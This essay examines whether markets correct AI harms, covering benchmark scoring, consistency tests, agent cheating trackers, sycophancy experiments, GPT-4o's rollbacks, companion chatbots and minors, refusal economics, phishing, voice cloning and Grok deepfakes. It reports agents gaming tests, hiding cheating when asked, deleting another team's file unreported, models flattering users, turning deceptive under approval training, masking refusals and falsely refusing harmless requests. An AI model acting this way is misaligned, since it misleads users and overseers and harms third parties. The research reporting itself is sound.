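By the ordinary score, o4-mini is slightly ahead of the other model, though it gave nearly three times as many false answers. A buyer who chose by that score would have picked the worse source of facts. Both models are now old, but any test that gives no credit for expressing uncertainty can produce the same result. *On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) lists eight widely cited benchmarks that were scored this way, including GPQA, MMLU-Pro and Humanity's Last Exam.

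Kalai and colleagues want the makers of the dominant benchmarks to change their scoring, because they think more hallucination tests would do little while those benchmarks still reward guesses. In November 2025 Artificial Analysis, a company that compares AI models, launched AA-Omniscience, a test that deducts points for wrong answers but not for declining to answer. Only three of the models in its first round scored above zero, meaning that they were right more often than wrong. The company later added the test to its general index.

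Other benchmarks still use the old rule. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that Google researchers published in November, marks every answer right or wrong and counts refusals as failures. That is reasonable for its questions, which ordinary people can answer, but it would be a poor rule for medicine. Outsiders mostly can't see how developers score answers during training, so a customer can't easily tell whether the incentive has changed there.

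### Right once and right every time

Even a fair score can mislead if it comes from a single attempt at each question. Kelly's benchmark has 544 questions in groups of four, 136 groups in all. The questions in a group test the same simple skill with small changes, such as different names or a different picture. One question asks how many coffee mugs in the foreground of an image have no steam rising from them. The researchers put every question to 18 AI models six times, then calculated how often a model would answer all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers.

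The five best models were right 96% to 98% of the time on a single attempt. On average, they got all 16 answers right in 85.8% of groups. Differences that look minor on single attempts became large when all 16 answers had to be right. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 was 6.6 percentage points behind OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra on single attempts and 29.4 points behind on getting all 16 right. About four of those 29 points came from refusals of harmless questions.

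If errors occurred at random, a model that was right 97% of the time would get 16 answers in a row right only about 61% of the time. The real figure is higher because errors cluster on particular questions. Across the models, roughly half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong on all six attempts, and the rest from questions that it sometimes got right. Users may catch the occasional errors by asking twice and comparing the answers, but asking again may falsely reassure them when the error is persistent.

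Asking a rival's model is a better check, but not a very reliable one, because models tend to get the same questions wrong. In one group, 15 of the 18 models failed the same version of a question about positions in space, while the other three versions caused few errors. The models' wrong answers may still differ, which would alert a careful user.

Users may also check the wrong parts of an answer. In the researchers' trials, people did worst on mathematical and logical questions and best on visual ones, while the models did the reverse. Misread images accounted for 73% of the models' wrong answers. Users who check what they themselves find hard will go over the logic and trust the model's reading of the image. In 40% of cases where a model failed a question, the answer was off by one or had a single wrong element, which is easy to miss.

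Users could in principle catch these errors, since a person could typically answer the questions in about a minute, but a user who checks every answer has done the work themselves. The failure rates are also weak evidence about everyday use, because the researchers kept only questions that at least one AI model had already gotten wrong. Individual volunteers also made mistakes, answering the original question in each group correctly 90.8% of the time, and nobody tested whether they would have been right 16 times in a row.

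The benchmark also shows how a seller could reduce quality without the user knowing. Many models have a setting for how much they reason before answering, and more reasoning costs more. At its lowest tested setting, GPT-6.2 Astra's single-attempt accuracy fell only from 97.8% to 94.9%, but its consistency fell from 92.4% to 74.3%. A deployer that chose the cheaper setting for its customer-service bot would save money on every question, and few users would see enough errors to suspect anything. This resembles the garage that charges for a new part and cleans the old one, though a deployer might choose the setting without intending to cheat anyone.

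### Agents that cheat on the task

An AI agent carries out a task by itself, for instance by editing files and running programs, and the user often sees only the result. The user may therefore miss reward hacking, in which the agent passes the check on its work without doing the work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports that 33% of agents cheated in the first round after being told that their work would count as accepted if it passed the visible tests. A customer who takes a passed test as proof of working code would have accepted the cheating agents' work.

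The AI security company Gray Swan launched its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* in December 2026. It compares how often agents from different developers cheat on ordinary tasks. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), the test has 25 scenarios in 11 software environments, with five repetitions of each variant. Cheating includes tampering with the scoring, crossing a boundary that the agent should respect, and reaching a goal in a way that defeats its purpose. In one scenario, an agent told to free up space in a shared store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

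| Model | Developer | Runs in which the agent cheated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | OpenAI | 0.8% |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | OpenAI | 1.1% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | Anthropic | 4.1% |
| Gemini 4 Neon | Google | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | Anthropic | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen | Google | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 | xAI | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | Google | 62.8% |

The margins of error are wide. Claude Opus 5.5 also scored 4.1%, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8%, so the test can't reliably distinguish it from models with similar scores, though it is easy to tell apart from a model that cheated in most of its runs.

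Asking an agent about its work is not a substitute for testing it. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) reports that when the UK government's AI Security Institute tested five leading models on cybersecurity tasks, all five cheated and most did not disclose it when asked.

Users catch some misconduct by themselves. The website Reward Hacking in the Wild has collected 3,607 reports of misbehaving agents from public posts, mainly on sites that programmers use. An AI classifier labeled 622 of them as destructive actions and 217 as reward hacking. Destructive actions may be more common than reward hacking, but they are also much easier to notice. Nobody verified the reports, and they omit any cheating that users missed.

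It is unclear whether customers already favor agents that cheat less. The tracker is too new to have influenced many contracts, and comparing cheating rates with sales would prove little, because the models with the lowest rates include some of the most capable, which people have other reasons to buy. A better test would compare models of similar ability and price to see whether those that cheat more lose customers now that the rates are public. In the meantime, price may be a poor guide to honesty. The Gemini 4 model with the lowest cheating rate was Neon, which Kelly and colleagues place in the middle of Google's range, below its flagship.

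### Who can notice on the user's behalf?

Supporters of market discipline can reply that customers don't need to find every error themselves. Few drivers could assess a car's crash safety, yet crash tests influence which cars they buy. Large buyers, independent testers and long experience might similarly reveal which AI products make more errors.

Large buyers can compare error rates more reliably than individuals because they see more answers. Suppose 500 employees each ask the two models from the earlier example 200 questions. Even if they catch only one error in ten, they will find about 1,000 in the worse model and 500 in the better one, a difference too large to be due to chance. But this comparison works only if someone collects the complaints and both models' errors are equally easy to spot. If the worse model's mistakes were so plausible that employees caught only one in 25, the company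 would count 400 and wrongly conclude that this model was the better one.

Professional buyers can also have experts check the work, and legal work offers some evidence of how well experts catch errors. In 2023 two New York lawyers filed a brief containing court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. The other side couldn't find the cases, and the judge imposed a $5,000 fine. Litigation is unusual because each side pays someone to look for the other's mistakes. When Stanford researchers tested specialist legal research tools from LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters in 2024, the tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, although law firms were already paying for them. Those tools are now out of date, but their buyers were about as well equipped to spot errors as any other buyers. The Australian department that missed the invented references in Deloitte's report was also a professional buyer.

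Independent testers can notice errors that users miss because they know the right answer in advance or watch everything the agent does. One published result can inform thousands of customers, but the tester can't easily charge everyone who benefits, so the market may supply too little testing. Faisal reports that Gray Swan gives its data away, pays for the public tests itself and sells private evaluations to AI developers. It has a written policy on conflicts of interest, but depending on developers for income gives it some reason not to offend them. Google's researchers had an obvious interest in their own benchmark and still ranked two OpenAI models at the top, which makes their ranking more believable.

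Tests also miss problems. AISI, the UK institute, uses an AI monitor to detect cheating, and its *Frontier AI Trends Report* calls the resulting figures lower bounds because the monitor may miss cases. An agent can also inflate its score by finding information about the solution that it wouldn't have in real use. NIST, the US standards agency, found such cases when it reviewed records of past evaluations. Gray Swan keeps its test questions private to stop developers from training on them, and Kelly's team holds back about 80% of theirs for the same reason. Customers can't inspect most of these questions, so they have to trust the tester more.

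A model that ranks well on one hazard may not rank well on another. Google's newest models did worse than OpenAI's on cheating but were among the strongest at resisting instructions that an attacker hides in a web page or document. A buyer therefore has to know which weakness matters for the job. The information also has to reach whoever chooses the model. A policyholder who types a question into an insurer's chatbot may not know which company's model is answering or how much reasoning the insurer pays for.

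Testing works best where somebody already knows the answer. An examiner can easily mark an answer about how many witnesses a will needs, but advice on investing a pension is much harder to mark because the result will take decades to arrive and will depend largely on the markets.

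## Harmful answers that users like

Publishing error rates helps customers who want fewer errors, but it does little about harmful answers that they enjoy. The market argument assumes that customers want the harm gone, and they may not in the case of sycophancy or emotional dependence. Sycophancy is flattery that can sacrifice the truth and the user's interests. Emotional dependence is reliance on a chatbot for comfort or company that has become hard to give up or has begun to replace contact with other people.

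Unlike an ordinary error, sycophancy can appeal to users who notice it. No lawyer wants an invented court case after learning that it is invented, but a user may like a chatbot because it always takes their side. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) found that people raised serious concerns in about 9% of user discussions of ChatGPT, for instance that constant validation could make users feel justified in cutting off relationships. Other users valued the support, and some treated it as an accessible form of therapy.

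### Experiments on flattering advice

The best-known experiments are in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, Science, 2026). The researchers first gave 11 AI models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they behaved badly. They chose only posts where forum users had judged the writer to be in the wrong. On average, the models sided with the writer 51% of the time.

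They then ran three experiments with 2,405 people in the United States. In two, participants imagined themselves in a quarrel taken from the forum and read a reply that either approved or disapproved of what they had done. In the third, participants discussed a real conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight rounds. The table compares people who got approval with those who got disapproval.

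| Experiment | People | Belief that they were in the right | Willingness to make amends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined conflict, warm or machine-like tone | 804 | 62% higher | 28% lower |
| Imagined conflict, reply labeled as human or AI | 801 | 43% higher | 21% lower |
| Real conflict, live chat | 800 | 25% higher | 10% lower |

In the live chats, the differences were about one point and half a point on a seven-point scale. Participants rated the approving replies 9% to 15% higher in quality. In the live chats, they also trusted the approving model more and said they were 13% more likely to use it again. Labeling a reply as AI-written lowered people's trust in it but didn't measurably weaken its influence.

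However, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) explain in the preprint that they told one version of OpenAI's GPT-4o to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable" and the other to treat them as the opposite. Some of the gap may therefore come from people's dislike of a chatbot that condemns them whatever they say. No one established who was right in the real conflicts either, so some participants who felt less need to apologize may not have owed an apology.

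In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) used a fairer comparison, a neutral AI that offered several perspectives and took no side. In one of their experiments, 500 people each briefly discussed a personal problem with three unlabelled AIs, one sycophantic, one neutral and one challenging, and chose which they would most like to continue with. 54.6% chose the sycophantic one, compared with the third expected by chance. People who chose it tended to say that it understood them best, but they were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

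In another experiment, researchers divided 1,364 people among the three AIs and a group with no AI. The AI groups discussed personal problems in 12 sessions over three weeks. By the end, users of the sycophantic AI were nearly as inclined to take a problem to it as to friends and family. They rated their satisfaction with their real-world social interactions at 5.51 out of 7, compared with 5.70 among users of the neutral AI. They spent no less time with other people, however. The difference in satisfaction was small, and the researchers had registered the measure as exploratory.

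Their results also weaken part of the case against flattery. In an additional experiment with 1,099 people, users didn't blame the other person in a conflict more, or consider that person's perspective less, after one conversation with the sycophantic AI than after one with the neutral AI. Cheng's team measured different things, so the two results don't flatly contradict each other. They had also found that people often read a neutral reply as approval, which would shrink the difference. Still, the large effects in the imagined quarrels probably overstate what a user would gain by switching from a flattering chatbot to a merely balanced one.

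### Does more flattery win more approval?

Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, found that users may stop rewarding extra flattery after a small amount. If users rewarded every increase, competing developers would keep adding more. The study gave one OpenAI model, GPT-5.4-mini, four sets of instructions, including its default, and measured how often each version still gave the right answer after a simulated user repeatedly pushed a wrong one. Separately, 200 people each discussed policy questions, such as a four-day working week, with one version and rated it from 1 to 5.

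| Version | Right answers after pressure | Satisfaction, compared with the objective version |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | 81.9% | – |
| Default | 59.6% | 0.64 higher |
| Mildly sycophantic | 44.7% | 0.47 higher |
| Strongly sycophantic | 8.7% | 0.52 higher |

Users liked the objective version least and also found it less respectful. But they didn't rate either sycophantic version significantly above the default, which already agreed with users a good deal. A developer would therefore risk lower ratings by making its model franker, but would apparently gain nothing by making it more flattering than the default. These results suggest that competition won't remove sycophancy, but not that it will keep making models more sycophantic.

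Participants never saw the accuracy scores, and the questions they discussed had no right answers, so they weren't knowingly preferring falsehood. The instructions changed both the model's manner and its willingness to disagree, and the experiment can't separate the effects of the two. If people disliked the manner, a developer could win customers with a model that disagrees more gracefully, and competition would help.

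The ratings that developers train on can reward harmful answers other than flattery. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined users' feedback on their conversations with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that seemed likely to weaken the user's own judgment or control were a small minority, but they received a higher share of thumbs-up ratings than usual.

Making a model franker can also fail to reduce the harm to users who switch to a more flattering rival. Suppose a developer has a million subscribers who each pay $240 a year. If it removes the flattery and 2% of them leave for such a rival, it loses $4.8 million a year in revenue, and those 20,000 people are still exposed to the harm.

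### Training a model to win an audience

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, tested what happens when approval becomes the explicit goal of training. They used two small open-weight models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, which wrote sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for politicians and social media posts about news stories. The procedure had four steps:

1. The model wrote two messages from the same set of facts.
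2. Twenty simulated people, all played by GPT-4o-mini with different biographies, commented on the messages and picked one.
3. The researchers trained the model on the message that won the most votes and, in one variant, on the comments as well.
4. The trained model competed against its untrained self on new products, candidates and stories.

GPT-4o then checked the messages for deception. The table shows results for the variant that used the comments. A gain of 5.9 points means the trained model won 55.9% of its contests, compared with the 50% expected in an equal match.

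| Task | Model | Gain in win rate | Deceptive messages before | Deceptive messages after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | Qwen | 0.5 points | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales | Llama | 5.9 points | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections | Qwen | 3.0 points | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections | Llama | 4.9 points | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media | Qwen | 7.5 points | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media | Llama | 2.4 points | 7.8% | 5.5% |

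Deception increased in five of the six rows, even though the models had instructions to stay truthful. In one example, a news article reported at least 78 deaths in a bombing, and the trained model wrote 80 in its post. In another, a sales pitch described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention the material.

The paper's summary makes the trade-off look sharper than this. It sets a 6.3% increase in sales beside a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training runs. The 14% is Llama's increase from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more deceptive pitches per thousand. GPT-4o checked the pitches three times, and in two checks the rate was the same before and after training. The evidence that sales pitches became more deceptive is therefore weak, while the near-tripling for Qwen's social media posts is much harder to dismiss. When El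 and Zou described the simulated people by age, income and education instead of by biography, election disinformation didn't rise on average, but populist rhetoric and misleading sales pitches did.

Real people shared some of the simulated buyers' preference for the trained Llama's product descriptions, choosing them in 520 of 925 pairwise comparisons (56.2%). But neither group received the product, so nobody could discover that the case wasn't silicone, return it or leave an angry review. The experiment leaves out most of the ways buyers punish a dishonest seller, so it is a better guide to one-off sales and to claims that buyers never check than to a shop that depends on repeat customers. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalize invented claims.

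In a real sale, the seller would be the customer who pays for such an AI, and the misled shopper would be a third party. The seller would notice only that sales had gone up.

### Two protests over GPT-4o

OpenAI has twice reversed a decision about GPT-4o because of its users. In spring 2025 GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT, which had 500 million weekly users according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. On April 25 the company finished releasing an update that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. OpenAI acknowledged in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that the new version flattered people, validated their doubts, fueled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

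OpenAI had added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training signals. It believes this and other changes combined to weaken the signal that had limited sycophancy. Before the release, some expert testers said the model's behavior felt slightly off. But the automated tests, none of which measured sycophancy, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. OpenAI went with the users' response and released the update, which it later called "the wrong call".

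Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, told Fortune (2025) that the company's published guide to how its models should behave had an entire section against sycophancy. But OpenAI gave more weight to the approval data than to the guide or the testers.

After the release, users mocked the model's replies online. OpenAI changed its instructions on Sunday, April 27, and began restoring the old version the next day. It also promised to test for sycophancy before future releases. Supporters of market discipline can count this as a success, since the company acted within days and before any court or regulator did. The trial users may have liked individual answers without noticing the pattern, which became obvious once thousands of people compared screenshots. Milder flattery might never have drawn public mockery.

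The second protest was against a change that reduced sycophancy. When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. In OpenAI's own tests, with prompts designed to provoke sycophancy, the new model gave sycophantic replies less than 6% of the time, down from 14.5%. Many users wanted GPT-4o back. Some had become attached to it, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026), and OpenAI soon restored it for paying subscribers.

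OpenAI (2026) explained that these subscribers had wanted more time to move their creative work and had preferred GPT-4o's conversational style and warmth. Their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which let users adjust how warm and enthusiastic replies are. Warmth and sycophancy are different but hard to separate in practice. Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher reported in Nature in 2026 that training a model to be warm can make it less accurate and more sycophantic. In Cheng's experiments, though, a friendlier tone didn't change how much a reply swayed people's judgment.

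In a conversation published by O'Reilly, Arvind Narayanan called changes of personality "a whole new switching cost". Someone attached to a chatbot has to give up what feels like a companion in order to switch, whereas a programmer has to adjust some code. Attached users may therefore stay with a product that harms them even when a safer one is free.

OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on February 13, 2026, though OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models* notes that software makers could still use it. The company said it did so because only 0.1% of users still chose the model each day. That figure understates demand, because only paying users could choose it and most users didn't pay. By then several families had sued OpenAI over deaths they linked to the model, so low usage may not have been the only reason.

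### Companion chatbots and minors

Companion chatbots are built for company and conversation, though many people use general chatbots the same way. Evidence that they cause emotional dependence is still limited. *How a Chatbot's Response Style Shapes a Classroom* (2026) summarizes a four-week randomized trial by Fang and colleagues, in which the assigned kind of chatbot use had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more were lonelier and more dependent on it, but this may be because lonely people use chatbots more.

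The most serious allegations concern teenagers. Many of the main events involved Character.AI, a service where users talk to invented characters.

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| February 2024 | Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, dies by suicide after months of conversations on Character.AI |
| October 2024 | His mother sues, the New York Times reports the case, and Character.AI announces new protections for minors the same week |
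| December 2024 | Two Texas families sue Character.AI, which announces a separate model for teenagers within days |
| April 2025 | Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California, dies by suicide after months of conversations with ChatGPT |
| August 2025 | Reuters reveals that Meta's internal rules allowed its chatbots to have romantic conversations with children, and Raine's parents sue OpenAI |
| September 2025 | OpenAI introduces parental controls, and the Federal Trade Commission demands information from seven companies |
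| October 2025 | California passes a law on companion chatbots, and Character.AI says it will end open-ended chat for under-18s |
| January 2026 | Character.AI and Google agree to settle several families' lawsuits, and OpenAI reports using age prediction in most markets |

Setzer's death alone prompted no public change from Character.AI. The company made its announcement eight months later, when the lawsuit and the press coverage came. Because they came together, the Florida case doesn't show which mattered more. Meta, however, removed the passages about children after Reuters asked about them, though nobody had sued over the rules, so press attention alone can evidently change a company's policy.

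The timing of an announcement is also imperfect evidence of its cause. Building a separate model for teenagers takes more than a few days, so Character.AI must have begun that work before the Texas families sued. The lawsuit may have affected only the timing of the announcement.

Legal and political pressure was probably the main reason for the biggest change, Character.AI's decision to end open-ended chat for minors. At the time, the company faced several lawsuits and a federal inquiry, California had just passed its law, and two senators had introduced a bill the day before to ban AI companions for minors. The company cited news reports and questions from regulators. Its ban went further than California's law required, perhaps to limit its liability or to get ahead of stricter rules. The company also gave up fairly little business, because fewer than a tenth of its users said they were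 under 18.

There is no public sign that losing customers prompted any of these changes. Teenagers who are attached to a chatbot are unlikely to demand less of it, and their parents often don't know what they talk about with it. Parents who pay for the service or control the phone could still put pressure on the company, but only after they learn about the danger. In these cases, they learned about it from lawsuits and the press.

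### The comparison with social media

Social media companies also offered something that users liked and many people thought was harming them. Narayanan and Kapoor's essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute points to both competition and the difficulty of tracing the harm to the product. TikTok's success pushed its rivals to fill their feeds with more algorithmic recommendations. Expectations about safety also take time to form. Transport has had more than a century to develop safety standards, and in the car's early decades few people thought manufacturers were responsible for safety.

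Some chatbot harms probably persist because they are hard to trace to the product. Without a controlled experiment, nobody could attribute a fall of 0.19 points in satisfaction with their social life to a chatbot. A suicide after months of conversation with a chatbot is easier to connect to the product, because there is a full written record that the family can read and newspapers can quote. The record doesn't prove that the chatbot caused the death, but it ties the product to a particular person far more closely than a scrolling history does. This may be why chatbot companies changed their products for minors within two years of the first widely reported death, while the argument over social media has lasted much longer.

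Even when users can tell which product causes a harm, competition may not correct it if they like the product. GPT-4o's admirers knew which product they wanted back. Better evidence will lead some people to leave a flattering chatbot, but others will stay despite it.

### May adults choose what they like?

Adults may reasonably object that this is their own business. People pay for sweets and sentimental films, and a lonely person may get real comfort from a chatbot that always takes their side. In the three-week experiment, users of the sycophantic AI felt better after conversations than users of the neutral one, and the average harm was small. OpenAI says it is working toward a version of ChatGPT based on "treating adults like adults". *Who's in Charge?* acknowledges that the high ratings for potentially disempowering conversations could reflect a lasting human desire to defer.

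The objection is strongest when people know what they are choosing, but often they don't. Cheng's participants described the sycophantic model as objective or fair about as often as they did the disapproving one. Someone who asks for an impartial opinion and gets flattery hasn't received what they wanted. Sycophancy is therefore partly a problem of undetected error, and telling users about it might change what they choose. Ibrahim's team didn't label its three AIs, so the 54.6% doesn't show how many people would still pick the sycophantic one if it were plainly described to them.

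Flattery also affects people who never chose it. Cheng's participants wrote letters to the other person in the quarrel. Of those who had read a disapproving reply, 75% apologized or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one. Flattery can thus deprive a partner or colleague of a deserved apology, and the chatbot's developer loses no sale because of it.

For adults, the case for intervention is much stronger when flattery is hidden than when the user has knowingly switched it on. Competition might serve both users who want flattery and those who don't, since 45.4% of the people in Ibrahim's experiment preferred one of the other two AIs. The argument from adult choice doesn't cover children, whom the law already protects from many products they enjoy.

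## Fraud, impersonation and sexual deepfakes

In fraud, impersonation and sexual deepfakes, the user gets what they want and somebody else suffers, whereas flattery mostly harms the person who enjoys it. A deepfake is an AI-made image, video or recording that appears to show a real person. When someone uses an AI tool to make a fake nude image from a colleague's photograph, the colleague may never have heard of the company that made the tool.

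The customers' share of the harm, s in the earlier formula, is therefore close to zero, so even an enormous harm gives the developer little commercial reason to act. A safeguard also drives away some honest customers, because every filter refuses some harmless requests (false refusals).

Suppose a hypothetical developer has a million customers who each pay $240 a year, and 1,000 of them are fraudsters. A new filter refuses requests from all 1,000, along with those from 5,000 honest customers whose requests look similar. If every fraudster cancels and so does one in ten of those honest customers, the developer loses 1,500 subscriptions, or $360,000 a year, and receives nothing from the pensioners whose savings the filter protects.

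### How users react to refusals

Much of the evidence comes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people type a request, see answers from two AI models and vote for the better one or declare a tie. *LLM Content Moderation and User Satisfaction* (Pasch, 2025) analyzed 49,938 of these comparisons. A classifier trained on 3,500 hand-labeled answers sorted the rest, with 88% accuracy in a test. It separated ethical refusals, which treat the request as objectionable, from technical ones, where the model lacks the ability or information to answer.

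| Answer | Wins | Ties | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 36% | 31% | 33% |
| Technical refusal | 16% | 39% | 46% |
| Ethical refusal | 8% | 41% | 51% |

An ethical refusal won only 4% of the time against a normal answer. After adjusting for the models involved and answer length, Pasch estimated that an ethical refusal lowered the chance of winning by 37 percentage points, and a technical refusal by 21. Nahar and colleagues found that people also dislike refusals a model makes to avoid an error. They seem to dislike moral objections more.

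Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, tested whether users' reactions to a refusal depend on their motives. They had 480 people in the United States role-play eight requests each, four with an innocent motive and four with a harmful one, and rate a prewritten reply to each. For example, a participant might ask for classic jokes to put in a light-hearted book or to rework into insults. Participants preferred full help whatever their motive, and they resented a refusal more when their motive was harmful than when it was innocent and the chatbot had refused by mistake.

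Of the types of refusal tested, participants disliked partial compliance least. This is the researchers' term for a vague reply with no usable detail and no statement that the model is refusing. It provoked less than half the negative reaction of a flat refusal, which may make it attractive to developers. But it works partly by hiding the refusal, so an honest user may take a deliberately useless answer for the best the model can do. The experiment can't show how real fraudsters react, because participants were only pretending to want something harmful and may not have minded much when they didn't get it.

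Users lose nothing by voting or rating, so votes and ratings may exaggerate how many people would leave. Kireyev (2026), in *RAW*, instead compared how often users sent another message after a refusal and after an answer. AI models generate text partly at random, so the same model sometimes refuses a request and sometimes answers a nearly identical one. Kireyev searched public logs of conversations with 15 models for such cases. The data allowed precise estimates for 13 combinations of model and user group. A refusal made users 3 to 17 percentage points less likely to continue in seven of these and had no clear effect in the other six.

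Comparing similar requests matters a good deal because people who make risky requests tend to leave early whatever the reply. For one model, Koala-13b, refusals were associated with a 21-point drop in the raw figures, but the adjusted estimate was 3 points and could have been due to chance. The effect also shrank across three versions of GPT-4, from 17.4 points for the March 2023 version to 9.8 for the January 2024 version. Developers may have learned to refuse more gracefully, or different people may have been using the later versions.

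Ending a conversation is a much smaller step than canceling a subscription, and the people in these logs were mostly enthusiasts and testers. I think the three studies together show that refusals reliably annoy people but only sometimes drive them away.

User retention is not always a good sign either. In one group of GPT-3.5 users who made many risky requests, 78% of the written messages that followed a refusal repeated the request or pushed it further. A company that measures success by messages sent would count these people as loyal. It would count a fraudster who gave up after one refusal as a lost user, even though the safeguard had worked.

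### Refusing honest users

False refusals probably account for much of the commercial cost. Pasch ran the refused requests through OpenAI's moderation filter, which checks for content such as violence, hatred and help with crime, and 70% were not flagged. Many of these were trivial, such as jokes or questions about cheating in a video game. Some may still have been harmful, since a polite letter from a fake charity contains nothing the filter would flag.

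Voters were slightly more forgiving when the refusal was justified. Ethical refusals won 11% of contests when the request was flagged and 7% when it wasn't. The difference may overstate voters' approval of justified refusals, because the figures don't adjust for how the other model responded. That model was probably more likely to refuse flagged requests too, and a refusal is more likely to win against another refusal.

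Competition gives developers a reason to reduce false refusals. They can do this by getting better at distinguishing fraudsters from legitimate users such as novelists, which helps customers and the public, or by refusing fewer requests of every kind, which is cheaper but lets more fraudsters through. Customers who want fewer interruptions can't easily tell which approach a developer has taken, and most have no reason to care.

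Fraudulent uses of AI are unusually hard to separate from legitimate ones because much of a fraudster's work looks like anyone else's. Reuters (2025) interviewed three people who had been forced to work in scam compounds in Southeast Asia. They said they routinely used ChatGPT to translate and to write believable replies to victims. A filter strict enough to stop this would also block many legitimate requests, such as help writing to a landlord in a foreign language.

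### What companies ship when little compels them

The same investigation tested whether six popular chatbots would write phishing emails aimed at elderly Americans. Phishing emails trick people into revealing passwords or bank details. Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI, wrote one when asked and suggested how to make it more urgent. ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini, Meta AI and DeepSeek mostly refused when the request was openly criminal, but reporters got all of them to help with very little effort. The refusals were also inconsistent. Grok refused one request, then granted it a few minutes later in a new conversation.

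The reporters and Fred Heiding, a Harvard researcher, then sent nine of the emails to 108 elderly volunteers, and about 11% of the volunteers clicked on a link. So the emails can work, though the reporters had picked the nine most convincing out of several dozen. The numbers are too small to rank the chatbots. All the models tested are now more than a year old, and newer ones may refuse more consistently.

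Two former OpenAI safety staff gave Reuters a commercial explanation for weak safeguards. Steven Adler said that the company with the loosest rules has "an advantage for getting traffic". Dave Willner, who led OpenAI's trust and safety team, said that AI companies balance refusing too much against refusing too little to stay competitive. Technical difficulty also contributes, since developers can't be sure a model will follow the rules they give it. But Google retrained Gemini after Reuters told the company about its results, so at least one developer was able to do more when a news agency was about to publish.

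Voice cloning is a clearer test of what companies do by choice, because honest customers can prove consent with little effort. Someone cloning their own voice can record a sentence of consent in under a minute. Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?* examined six products in 2025 and found that four lacked basic steps against unauthorized cloning. IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025) names the four as ElevenLabs, Speechify, PlayHT and Lovo. These companies only asked users to declare, by ticking a box or in a similar way, that they had the right to clone the voice. Descript, one of the other two, required a recorded statement of consent, though Consumer Reports thought users could get around it.

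A strict check would turn away a few honest customers, such as a family that wants to hear a dead parent read a story, and some others would give up at the extra sign-up step. Those losses are much smaller than what a general chatbot can lose through false refusals, yet four of the six companies still chose the tick box.

A newer test found little improvement at one of them, Speechify. The Consumer Federation of America's *Draft Complaint* (2026), dated July 27, says that the company now also asks users to read a script aloud, but that neither step establishes whether the speaker agreed to the cloning. When testers used the service, it read out well-known scam messages in cloned voices. Law students at the University of California, Los Angeles, prepared the complaint to persuade regulators to act, so it argues one side. Still, it suggests that sixteen months of bad publicity had not led the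 company to adopt a reliable check.

The complaint's figures give some idea of how little of the harm the seller bears. Speechify's cheapest plan with voice cloning costs $19 a month. Americans aged 60 and over who reported a scam to the FBI in 2025 lost an average of more than $38,000. Reported losses to impostor scams of all kinds came to $3.5 billion that year, though nobody knows how much of that involved voice cloning or any other use of AI.

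### The Grok image scandal

The most public test of whether customers punish companies for sexual deepfakes came in January 2026. xAI then owned the social network X, where its chatbot Grok has an account. Users could ask Grok to alter a photograph, and it would post the result publicly. On December 31, 2025, Musk shared a Grok-made picture of himself in a bikini. Requests for similar pictures of real women and children then multiplied.

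Conger, Freedman and Thompson (2026) report in the New York Times article *Elon Musk’s Grok A.I. Chatbot Made Millions of Sexualized Images* that Grok made more than 4.4 million images in nine days, up from 311,762 in the previous nine. They used two AI models to sort 525,000 of the images, checked a selection by hand, and estimated that at least 1.8 million of the 4.4 million were sexualized images of women.

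The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, also counted images of men and children and arrived at just over 3 million, including more than 23,000 showing children. The figure for children comes from 101 images in a sample of 20,000, so chance alone could make it about a fifth too high or too low.

Usage of X and Grok went up. On January 6 X's head of product announced the highest engagement in the company's history, without mentioning the images. Reuters' *Musk's AI chatbot Grok gains US market share amid sexualized images backlash* (2026) reported that Grok's share of the American chatbot market rose from 14% in December to 17.8% in January, more than three times the average monthly gain over the previous eleven months. Its shares for ChatGPT, Gemini and Grok add up to 100%, so the figures seem to leave out smaller rivals. Kantrowitz (2026), who first published the data in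 the newsletter Big Technology, gives Grok 15.2% of daily users of chatbot apps and notes that downloads surged just as the news broke.

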